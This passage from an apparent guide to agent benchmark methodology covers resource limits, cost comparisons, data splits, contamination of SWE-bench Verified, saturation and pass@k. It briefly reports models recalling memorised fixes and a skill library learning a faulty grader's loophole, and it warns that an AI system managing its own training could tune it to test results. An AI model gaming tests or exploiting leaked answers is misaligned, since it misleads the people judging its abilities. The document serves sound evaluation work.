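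A model that leads another by 20 points in one harness will probably still lead in a different harness, but a model that leads by five points may not. Results obtained with one model are of little use for choosing a harness for another.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from February 2026 that varied only the machine. Anthropic ran the experiment after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of errors in its own computing cluster.

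Terminal-Bench specifies how much memory and processor power each task should have. Software that runs containers has two settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, so a container that briefly exceeded its memory limit was shut down, even if the agent was doing well. The service behind the official leaderboard allowed containers to exceed the limit briefly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's rules forbade submitters to change the limits on time, processors, memory and storage. These rules would not have revealed the difference, because two evaluators can use the same limits and enforce them differently.

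Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser limit. The table shows the results for strict enforcement, a limit of three times the specified resources, and no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
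|---|---|---|
| 1 × specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3 × specification | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | about 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, mostly stopped containers from crashing during short peaks in memory use. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not heading toward a correct solution anyway.

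Beyond that point, errors dropped by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so more than 2 points must have had another cause. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running many programs at once.

The task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some language models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the installation finishes and the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models program the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can work under a generous limit, but a tight one favours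 the second.

Both limits are reasonable, because someone who wants to run agents on small, cheap machines should care how few resources they use, while a company with large servers may not. But a single score can't show both how well an agent works with few resources and how well it works with ample ones, and readers need to know the limit to tell which it shows.

Other Claude models showed the same tendency to varying degrees. Anthropic did not test models from other companies rigorously. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, it ran 227 problems ten times each and found that a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The multiple of three therefore applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0, and other benchmarks need their own. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for every task, far enough apart to prevent accidental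 crashes but close enough that any change in score is within noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Time limits change a test in much the same way. Most tasks in the first Terminal-Bench had a five-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench, when the company behind OB-1 set its own limit of 30 minutes, the agent had more time on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three.

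A tight time limit also makes scores depend on things unrelated to the agent's skill. A model replies more slowly when many people are using the provider's servers, so an agent can run out of time on a task it could pass when the servers are less busy. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it has not measured this formally.

In version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench team repaired eight tasks that had tight limits. For version 4.0, it applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. The team ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that were still generous enough not to affect the results. It recalibrated memory and processors and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit.

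That output limit can also affect a score. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit the limit. The team had not turned on an option that allows up to 128,000 output tokens, and acknowledges that doing so might have helped.

An eight-hour limit is long enough that slow servers don't determine the result of most trials, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent is fast. A longer limit also doesn't help an agent whose harness never returns from a hung command. Across Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a second benchmark, Li and colleagues found 34 trials in PI that were still stuck this way when they ended.

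Fable 5's score rose by more than ten points between versions 3.0 and 4.0, but the new release also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the extra time and memory.

### Equal spending, equal time or each agent at its best

Once time and memory are plentiful, money becomes the main limit. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in the PI harness and $19.94 in the DSH harness, where it made 11,879 model calls compared with 2,560 in PI. It also solved five fewer of the 63 tasks in DSH, but that difference could be due to chance.

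In *FrontierHarness Eval*, Runta ran Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations on identical machines. The best configuration passed 20 of its 30 trials and the worst passed 15, but 30 trials each are too few to rank them. The median cost per task varied much more, from $1.05 to $18.34. In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10 percent more with another. A harness with a short preamble wasn't always cheaper, because a model may take more steps in it.

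A comparison of **agents at their best** lets each agent use the settings that give it the highest score. It shows what agents can do when money hardly matters, which is useful for tracking progress or judging whether a model could do something dangerous. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 91.9 percent in a mode that uses several agents at once. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench page lists only the best-scoring harness for each model. That score is a reasonable estimate of what the model can do, but listing only the best favours models that people have submitted in many harnesses, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

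Buyers can choose between agents by comparing their scores at equal spending. Otherwise, a developer can raise a score just by paying for more attempts. *DeltaSelect* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and colleagues, who showed that repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agent designs. An agent that makes five attempts and submits the most promising one may beat a more capable agent that makes only one.

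Evaluators often plot cost against success and identify the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents for which no alternative is both cheaper and more successful. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra in DSH was not on the frontier, because the same model in PI was cheaper and scored higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that fewer than a third of the models it tested were on the frontier of a typical benchmark, and that the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. It also found that higher reasoning effort gave an equal or lower success rate in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones may make better use of the extra effort.

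The frontier also gives an estimate for budgets that nobody tested. *AgentBalance* (2025) uses a straight line between neighbouring points. If one agent succeeds at rate p_1 for a cost of b_1 and the next at rate p_2 for a cost of b_2, the estimated rate for a budget B between the two is

P(B) = p_1 + (p_2 − p_1) × (B − b_1) / (b_2 − b_1)

If GPT-6.1 Sol (58.2 percent for about $600) and Opus 5.5 (64.8 percent for about $4,700) were adjacent points on the frontier for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the estimated score for $2,650 would be 61.5 percent. A company could get about that score for that amount by sending a random half of its tasks to each model.

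Another simple measure is the cost per success, c/p, where c is the average cost of a trial and p is the success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, it was about $7.70 in PI and $38 in DSH. This measure includes the money spent on failed trials but not any harm the failures cause, so it suits work where failures are easy to spot and the task can be tried again. It would be misleading for an agent that issues refunds.

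A model that uses few tokens can still be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when it counted tokens, but in only one when it counted dollars. Prices also change, so a report that gives both token counts and dollar costs lets readers recalculate the cost later.

A comparison at **equal time** shows which agent to use when someone is waiting for the result. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* runs every model in Terminus 2 and lists the duration next to the score. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 73.2 percent but took 38 minutes per test, while Opus 4.8 scored 70.0 percent in under eight. Opus may well be the better choice for a programmer who needs an answer within ten minutes, but the averages can't confirm this because they don't show how many of GPT-5.5's successes came within that time.

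Evaluators could apply a shorter time limit to finished trials by counting only the successes that came before it. This saves money, but it may underestimate agents that would have worked differently had they known the limit. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has told agents how long they have. A fair test of a ten-minute limit would also tell agents the limit and run the trials again.

### What a report has to state

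Reproducing a score requires the run's settings as well as the names of the model and its harness. Terminal-Bench's published results for version 2.1 include two scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2, 65.6 percent on the leaderboard and 70.7 percent in a comparison with version 2.0.

| Part of the system | What to state |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, any tasks left out, number of trials per task |
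| Model | Exact version, the company that served it, numerical precision if known |
| Harness | Version, tools, prompts, every change from the default settings |
| Reasoning and tokens | Effort setting, limits per response and per task, when the harness shortens the history |
| Machine | Guaranteed and maximum memory, processors, storage, any graphics processor |
| Time | Limits per task and per command, whether the agent knew them, date of the run |
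| Network | What the agent could reach |
| Errors | Which failures led to a rerun, a zero or the removal of a trial |
| Use | Tokens, money and time spent |

For a customer-service benchmark, the user simulator's settings belong on the list too.

A label alone doesn't fully describe some of these entries. Li and colleagues requested "high" reasoning effort in every harness but warn that "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking in each. Epoch AI notes that some agent software changes the effort by itself, in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can also affect the score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one.

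The rule for handling errors is easy to overlook. If an agent passes 50 of 100 trials and six of the other 50 crash because of the machine, its score is 50 percent when the evaluator counts the crashes as failures and 53.2 percent when the evaluator removes them. Liu and Han removed such trials, while Li and colleagues reran them and gave a zero if the last run still had no valid result.

An online digest titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives a good example of how to disclose test conditions in its entry on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 82 percent with the Terminus 2 harness at maximum effort, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks and limits of a million tokens per task and 32,000 per response. Each container was guaranteed the specified resources and could use up to three times as much. The standard time limits applied. Public run records from Harbor also give the harness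 version and each task's token use, cost and errors, such as timeouts.

Even a complete record may not be enough to repeat a run, because evaluators often use a model through its developer's servers, and the developer can retire it. DeepSeek retired one of the models Liu and Han were testing during their study, and requests using its old name now go to its successor.

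## Train, development and test splits

A reproducible score is still misleading if the developer has used the test tasks to improve the agent. Researchers therefore divide tasks into three sets. They use the *training set* to teach the agent, the *development set* (or validation set) to choose between versions of it, and the *test set* to measure the version they chose.

### What each set is for

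Training can change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It can also keep the weights fixed and change the text the model receives, such as a prompt, a memory of earlier trials or a library of skills (short files of advice). The training, development and test sets have the same purposes in both cases.

| What changes | Use of the training tasks | Use of the development tasks |
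|---|---|---|
| Weights | Updating the weights after each batch of trials | Choosing settings and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) |
| Prompt | Finding instructions that fail and rewriting them | Choosing the best wording |
| Memory | Collecting trajectories or notes to store | Deciding how much the agent retrieves |
| Skill library | Writing and revising skills | Choosing a version of each skill and deciding when to show it |

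The developer runs the final version on the test set, reports the score and changes nothing afterwards. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of skills for medical agents, used 62 tasks to revise the skills, 60 to select a version and 87 to test it. It also tested the finished skills with other models and harnesses, without editing them in response to the results. Such edits would have turned the test tasks into training tasks.

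A development score can't replace a test score. If a developer tries 20 prompts on the development tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects luck as well as quality and will tend to fall on new tasks.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a skill library helps an agent with τ-bench's retail tasks. The executor, the harness and the user simulator stay fixed. The agent attempts the training tasks, another program turns the trajectories into skills, and the developer freezes the library. The agent then attempts every test task both with the library and without it. If its success rate on task i is s_i with the library and c_i without, the estimated effect over n tasks is

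Δ = [(s_1 − c_1) + (s_2 − c_2) + … + (s_n − c_n)] / n

The trials without the library are the untrained control. A published score for the same model is a poor substitute because a different harness or simulator could account for the whole difference in scores.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the control matters when training changes the weights. After training on retail tasks from τ²-bench, a small Qwen model succeeded in 40.2 percent of trials, compared with 41.2 percent before training. On ToolWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, training raised the same model's success rate from 49.0 to 74.9 percent.

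The control should also have the same limits on steps, tokens and attempts as the agent with skills, because skills lengthen the prompt and an agent that reads them may take more steps. Training trials count towards the budget too, so a library that took 1,000 of them to build should do better than a simpler use of the same trials, such as copying a few successful trajectories into the prompt. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, points out that a claim about equal budgets needs a common rule for counting resources, and that listing each method's resource use next to its success rate isn't enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), every memory method learns from the same 50 training tasks in each round and is tested on the same held-out tasks.

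Even a fair comparison with an untrained agent doesn't establish where an improvement came from. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a frozen model attempts tasks from τ²-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. A second agent, built on Claude Code, reads the failures and writes advice, but never sees the test tasks. Its advice may include knowledge it already had as well as lessons from the failures. To separate the two, researchers could add a control in which it writes advice from only the policy and the list of tools.

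A skill can also be useful but hard to find. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes running each task without skills, with the right skill supplied, and with a library that the agent has to search for it. It runs the two skill conditions with and without memory to separate the effect of skills from that of memory. *Learning by Doing* (2026) used the harder setup for the banking tasks of τ³-bench, requiring the agent to choose from a list of all 31 skills.

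*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) replaces τ-bench's simulated customer with a first message that contains all the details of the request. This removes the variation that a simulator causes, but the modified benchmark no longer tests whether the agent asks the right questions, so its scores aren't comparable with ordinary τ-bench scores.

### Official and improvised splits

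AgentBench has a development set and a test set. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports 4,803 available training tasks and a standard test set of 300 for AgentBench's database tasks. *Turbo Harness* (2026) divides 300 database tasks into 120 for training, 60 for validation and 120 for testing. If these are the standard 300, as the number suggests, the 120 training tasks in *Turbo Harness* are test tasks in *Harness-R1*.

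The original τ-bench has separate training tasks and 115 test tasks for retail, but only one set of 50 tasks for airline. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses those 50 airline tasks both to build training conversations and to test the agent in new conversations. It labels the airline result "seen-task" and does not present it as evidence of performance on new tasks.

τ²-bench has official splits for training experiments. The test sets contain 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks. According to Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, the training sets contain 74 retail and 30 airline tasks. The τ²-bench repository also has a "base" split with the complete task set, which people must use when they only want to evaluate an agent. The software selects this split by default, which can catch out someone who has trained an agent. Of the 114 retail tasks in the base split, 74 are training tasks.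 An agent that passes 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the 40 new ones would score 79 percent.

The 97 banking tasks had no such split, so Wang, Lu and colleagues made their own. *Turbo Harness* did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 45 tasks for training and 44 for testing, so each test task is worth 2.3 percentage points. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* instead trains on a separate collection of terminal tasks and keeps all of Terminal-Bench for testing.

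Separate benchmarks can share tasks. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both selected from the original SWE-bench, so *EnvHarness* (2026), which trained on tasks from Lite, could test on only 407 of the 500 Verified tasks. Mistakes in loading a split are also easy to make and hard to notice, so *EMMA* (2026) gives each split a digital fingerprint, and its software stops if the loaded tasks don't match. AppWorld, one of the benchmarks it uses, is officially split into 90 training tasks, 168 normal test tasks and 417 harder test tasks.

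### How a random split leaks

A random split assigns each task to only one set, but the sets still share whatever the tasks have in common. In τ-bench's retail domain, all tasks use the same policy, database and 15 tools. They may also follow similar patterns, and the same model usually simulates every customer.

Yusuf Rossi, for example, wanted to exchange two items. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so the agent failed when it filed the first exchange before considering the second. An agent could learn from this to collect all of a customer's requests before filing anything, which would also help with Mei Davis, who wants a return and an exchange. If Yusuf's task is in the training set and Mei's is in the test set, no task has leaked, but the agent has already seen the mistake it needs to avoid.

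Whether it is a problem that the agent has learned one shop's rules depends on the claim being made. Learning them is useful if the agent will handle that shop's returns, but the result is much weaker evidence that the agent can follow a different shop's rules.

ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores, has 134 "unseen" test games with new arrangements of objects, but the objects can still be found using their usual locations in the training games. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches places in a fixed order, based on where objects were most often found in the training games. At each place, the script checks only whether the object is there, and when it finds the object, it follows a standard routine. It solved all 134 games, while the expert program that comes with the benchmark solved 90.3 percent.

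Chen and Chen also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld. It solved 91.8 percent of the unseen games with observations intact and 74.6 percent when they blanked out every observation, although the list of permitted actions still showed which objects were within reach. A memory or skill library could raise ALFWorld scores in the same way, by recording where objects usually are.

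Some splits separate trajectories but not tasks. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a program to predict from the beginning of a trajectory whether the agent will fail. No trajectory appears in more than one set, but all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks appear in every set. The program could therefore do well partly by learning which tasks are hard. This split may be adequate for testing a monitor that will be used on familiar tasks, but the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

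A better method is to group tasks by what they share and keep each group on one side of the split. Wang, Lu and colleagues did this with the banking tasks, so tasks that depend on the same documents were either all in the training set or all in the test set. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) holds out whole job roles in some experiments. An agent might learn to work with PDF files from the tasks of data engineers and product managers, then be tested on those of a specialist in generative AI. Grouping leaves fewer independent groups to test on, and it can't separate tasks by a feature they all share. The retail tasks, for example, all use the same policy, so no split of them can test an agent on a new one.

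### From new tasks to new domains

Tests of generalisation differ in how much of the agent's learning still applies. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest.

| What is new in the test | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|
| Only the trial | The solution to that task |
| The task | The policy, tools, database and typical traps |
| The policy or tools | Experience with the same kind of work |
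| The whole domain | General habits, such as checking before acting |

Any of these tests can also include a new simulator. The ranking is only approximate, because a small policy change may not hurt an agent's performance, while an agent may fail a difficult new task even in a familiar domain.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) trained an agent on its own attempts at 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and tested it on the same 375, which is the easiest kind of test. On the banking tasks, the share of trials with a low reward fell from 92.8 to 63.6 percent. The paper calls this "within-benchmark self-improvement", so it makes no claim about unseen tasks.

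Wang, Lu and colleagues tested agents on new tasks in the same domain as the training tasks. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed 25.0 percent of banking trials at first and 48.3 percent after imitating example conversations. Reinforcement learning on the original training tasks raised this to 55.8 percent. With SENTINEL, which keeps generating practice tasks based on the agent's current mistakes, it reached 60.8 percent.

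Gains are much smaller in new domains. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) simulate customers with different emotions, who may leave if the agent wastes their time. The team trained Qwen models on conversations from four domains (airline, retail, telecom and telehealth) and tested them on six others, including restaurants and schools. They also tested agents that other researchers had trained. The table shows average success rates for models with 8 billion parameters.

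| Model | Airline, retail and telecom | Six other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.8% | 16.5% |
| Tracer-Low, trained by Singh and colleagues | 47.8% | 20.7% |
| Simia-Tau, with reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 14.0% |
| AReaL | 24.3% | 7.5% |

Tracer-Low gained 15 points in familiar domains and about 4 in new ones. Simia-Tau gained 2 points in familiar domains and scored below the untrained model in new ones. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), which introduced Simia-Tau, reports success rates of 49.0 percent for airline and 52.9 percent for retail on τ²-bench. On the new airline and retail tasks, Simia-Tau scored 30.0 and 39.1 percent, while the untrained model scored 20.0 and 37.1 percent.

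This comparison favours Tracer-Low because the software that generated its training conversations also generated the test tasks, and both used emotional customers. The six domains were new to Tracer-Low, but the tasks were similar in style to its training data. Singh and colleagues report that Tracer-Low also improved on τ-bench and a related benchmark, which have different tasks and simulators, so familiarity with the style probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

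Training in one domain can also make an agent worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld, a web shop, a simulated laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Training in ALFWorld raised the model's success rate there by 60.6 points but lowered it from 38.3 to 30.5 percent in the web shop and from 18.0 to 10.0 percent in the laboratory. In this set of experiments, all 12 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment produced a score below the model's score before training.

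Liu, Guan and colleagues reduced some of these losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training environment. Their model scored 21.9 percent in ALFWorld before any training in the web shop, 17.0 percent after training there without the added details, and 25.8 percent after training with them. Their main experiments used one small model, so larger models may lose less.

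Training can also transfer well. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support department and tested it on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks with unfamiliar software. The model's success rate rose from 18.8 to 25.6 percent. *GOAT* (2025) also found gains with tools that shared nothing with those in the agent's training.

Tests on new domains usually change the tools and policies too, so they can't show which change caused a failure. A more precise test would keep the shop, the database and the tools but change one rule. If the new rule allowed both a return and an exchange on one order, an agent that had merely learned to refuse the combination would wrongly refuse Mei's request.

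### When the customer changes

Bao and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed the simulated customer, replacing random sentences in its messages with a note that they were inaudible. The customer wasn't told that the agent had missed anything. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with customers whose messages were intact succeeded in 53.9 percent of τ²-bench retail trials when messages were intact and 41.2 percent when each sentence had a 40 percent chance of being replaced.

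Making the training conditions resemble the test isn't always enough to produce good results. A model trained with the difficult customers at the 40 percent rate succeeded in just 39.2 percent of trials under those conditions. Standard training with unclear customers gave no advantage beyond the variation between runs on either benchmark. A different training method, which compared similar moments in different conversations, did better on ToolWOZ.

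Bao and colleagues trained agents with two different simulator models. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. They consider this experiment exploratory. The reversal is a good reason not to draw conclusions from one checkpoint.

An average score over environments can hide losses in some of them. *MIMESIS* tests trained agents with several commercial models simulating the user. With GPT-5.6 in this role, the agents from all four training methods scored higher on average than the untrained agent, but two of them did worse than it on a persuasion task from their own training environments.

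### Choosing a version by its test score

A developer can overfit to a test set without training on it. If someone tries several prompts, memories or checkpoints on the test tasks and reports the best result, the reported score benefits from luck. Suppose K checkpoints all have the same real success rate p, and each goes through N independent trials. The highest observed rate is then, on average, about

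p + c_K × √(p(1 − p) / N)

where c_K grows slowly with K and is about 1.87 for 20 checkpoints. With p at 55 percent and N at 120, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score about 63 percent. The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If many tasks are nearly certain passes or failures, luck matters less.

Wang, Lu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two training steps, tested each one three or four times on the test tasks, and reported the highest score. Their comparison between SENTINEL and ordinary reinforcement learning is still informative because both methods had this advantage, and SENTINEL also scored higher when they averaged neighbouring checkpoints. The comparison with the much larger Kimi K3 is weaker because Kimi had no series of checkpoints to choose from, and SENTINEL's small airline model beat it by 81.2 to 75.0 percent, or five trials out of 80.

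Bao and colleagues used validation tasks to select checkpoints from a list of training steps fixed in advance. Liu, Guan and colleagues avoided selection by averaging the last four checkpoints. *EAU* (2026), a system that adjusts its own training environment, does not allow test scores or trajectories to influence later training runs. This rule is important when an AI system manages the training, because the system could otherwise base hundreds of small decisions on test results.

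Skill systems have further settings that need to be tuned on a development set. *SkillsInjector* (2026) shows an agent only skills whose predicted usefulness exceeds a threshold, and it uses held-out development tasks to set a separate threshold for each τ²-bench domain. Choosing the thresholds by test score would have fitted the system to the test set, even if every skill came from the training set.

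### Learning during the test

An agent with a memory can keep learning during the test. If it stores a lesson from task 1, it may do better on task 2, so its score can depend on the order of the tasks. If it sees which trials the grader passed, it also has information it may lack in real use, where customers often don't know whether an agent has followed the policy.

*Learning by Doing* prevents this by giving agents a fixed snapshot of the skill library. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) also freezes its library before the test. Its test tasks put familiar skills in a new context, add misleading elements or require several skills at once. The agent can also repeat the training tasks with the finished library, but the benchmark reports these results separately because success on repeated tasks may only mean the library contains the answers.

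Learning during use can be valuable, but testing an agent with a frozen library doesn't measure it. A test of this ability should report how success changes over a sequence of tasks, try several task orders, and specify what feedback the agent receives. A control agent would attempt the same sequence without storing anything. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* recommends reporting when information enters the memory and which later decisions can use it.

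### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

A careful split can't protect a test that was already in the model's original training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, which often include benchmark tasks or the material those tasks came from. An agent that remembers a solution can pass without searching for it during the trial, and its trajectory may look normal.

SWE-bench Verified was particularly exposed to contamination because its 500 tasks are real bugs from popular open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for prior exposure to these tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, fix and tests, then prompted three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model checked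 their responses for details that could not have come from the prompts.

All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Opus reproduced a changed passage of code and the comment above it. Gemini gave details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID number.

These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how much this raised the models' scores. Recalling a fix may not raise a model's score if it takes 15 turns of leading questions to draw the fix out, or if the model could easily have worked it out anyway. Estimating the effect directly would require new tasks of the same difficulty, which are hard to produce when the tasks are bugs from particular projects.

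Faulty tests made the contamination more harmful. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent). If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, close to the best reported score of 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model referred to the later version of the software that introduced this parameter.

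OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where an investigation of both benchmarks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in Verified. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation because of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which shows that low contamination alone doesn't make a benchmark valid.

Benchmark builders can password-protect their files or add canary strings, but canary strings only work if developers filter out files containing them from their training data. They also do little for tasks taken from public projects, because the original fix remains online without one.

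### Private tests and freshly generated tasks

Keeping the test tasks secret is the most direct way to protect a test split. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI has experts write new tasks privately and has trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The repairs to τ-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 depended on public files. With a private benchmark, readers have to trust the owner, who may sell one of the models under test. The tasks don't stay completely secret either, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

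A benchmark can publish some tasks and keep comparable ones private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than other models' results would predict, contamination is a plausible explanation. The private tasks need to be as difficult as the public ones, and an independent reviewer should check them for faults.

Another option is to generate new tasks as needed. According to the unofficial guide *Tau3 Bench*, the code that combines faults into telecom tasks is public, so anyone can produce combinations that aren't in the benchmark. This protects against memorised tasks, but not against training on the same individual faults.

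*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated harder tasks for τ²-bench, and models with nearly perfect scores on the original tasks did worse on the new ones. The drop shows that these models still had room to improve at the same kind of work. It doesn't prove that they had memorised the original tasks, since the new ones were meant to be difficult.

### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best agents solve almost all of its solvable tasks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen without contamination, simply because agents improve. Scores on a saturated benchmark may be well below 100 percent if the remaining tasks are faulty.

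Terminal-Bench gives this as one reason for creating version 3.0. The table shows six models that the project tested on both versions.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |

Version 3.0 separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 much more clearly than version 2.1 does. Fable 5's lead grew from 4.9 points to 12.7, but with five trials per task, and treating all trials as independent, the standard error of the difference would rise only from about 2.6 points to 3.2.

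Version 3.0 has harder tasks and covers more kinds of work, and either change could favour Fable 5, so the larger gap doesn't mean that Fable 5 improved relative to Opus 4.8. The order of some other models changed too, with Grok 4.5 falling from second to fourth. The older result may be more relevant to someone who wants an agent for the simpler jobs in version 2.1.

### Removing tasks and numbering versions

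Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0. Two were saturated, two caused models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The project considers a task saturated when all the latest models it compares, including the smaller ones, solve it in all five attempts.

Removing such tasks saves money but also lowers scores. If an agent has a success rate of s on n tasks and always passes the k tasks that are removed, its new rate is

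(n × s − k) / (n − k)

An agent that scores 33.8 percent on 74 tasks would drop to about 32 percent if two tasks it always passes were removed, even though the agent had not changed. Removing tasks that models refuse raises those models' scores and also hides refusals that a user might care about.

A new version number can mean that people should rerun the agents, regrade the old results or reuse them as they are, depending on what changed. A new instruction, different tools or more memory could affect what agents do, so these changes require a rerun. Correcting a test that was too strict or had a loophole requires only regrading, and correcting the documentation requires neither.

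In the log-rotation task, a longer time limit would require new trials. Replacing the test that searched for `su shop shop` would only require regrading the existing ones, if the project had saved the configuration and log files. The agent that used `chmod` would then pass.

Benchmark version numbers help only if people report them with their scores. The testing software EvalScope still offers τ²-bench at version 0.2.0 alongside the corrected tasks of τ³-bench, so two airline scores can come from different tasks even if both evaluations used current software.

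Regrading isn't enough when an agent has learned from the old grader. A skill library built with the faulty log-rotation test may contain the advice to add `su shop shop` and stop once the error disappears. The new test would correctly fail trials that followed this advice, but the advice would still be in the library. The developer would have to rebuild the library with the corrected training tasks and run the test again.

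## Success rates, repeated trials and statistical error

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, even if the benchmark hasn't changed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same model earned between 0 and 67.9 percent of the points on one task, although the software started in the same state every time. Evaluators therefore repeat trials and need a rule for combining several results per task into one score.

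### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and passes c of those trials. Its success rate on the task is c/n, and benchmarks usually report the average over all tasks. Two other measures use the same trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. The estimates for one task are

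pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The formulas work by counting groups of trials. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n trials, of which C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures.

Suppose an agent passes 6 of 8 trials. The 8 trials contain C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups of four, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Every group of four includes at least one success, because only two trials failed, so pass@4 is 1.

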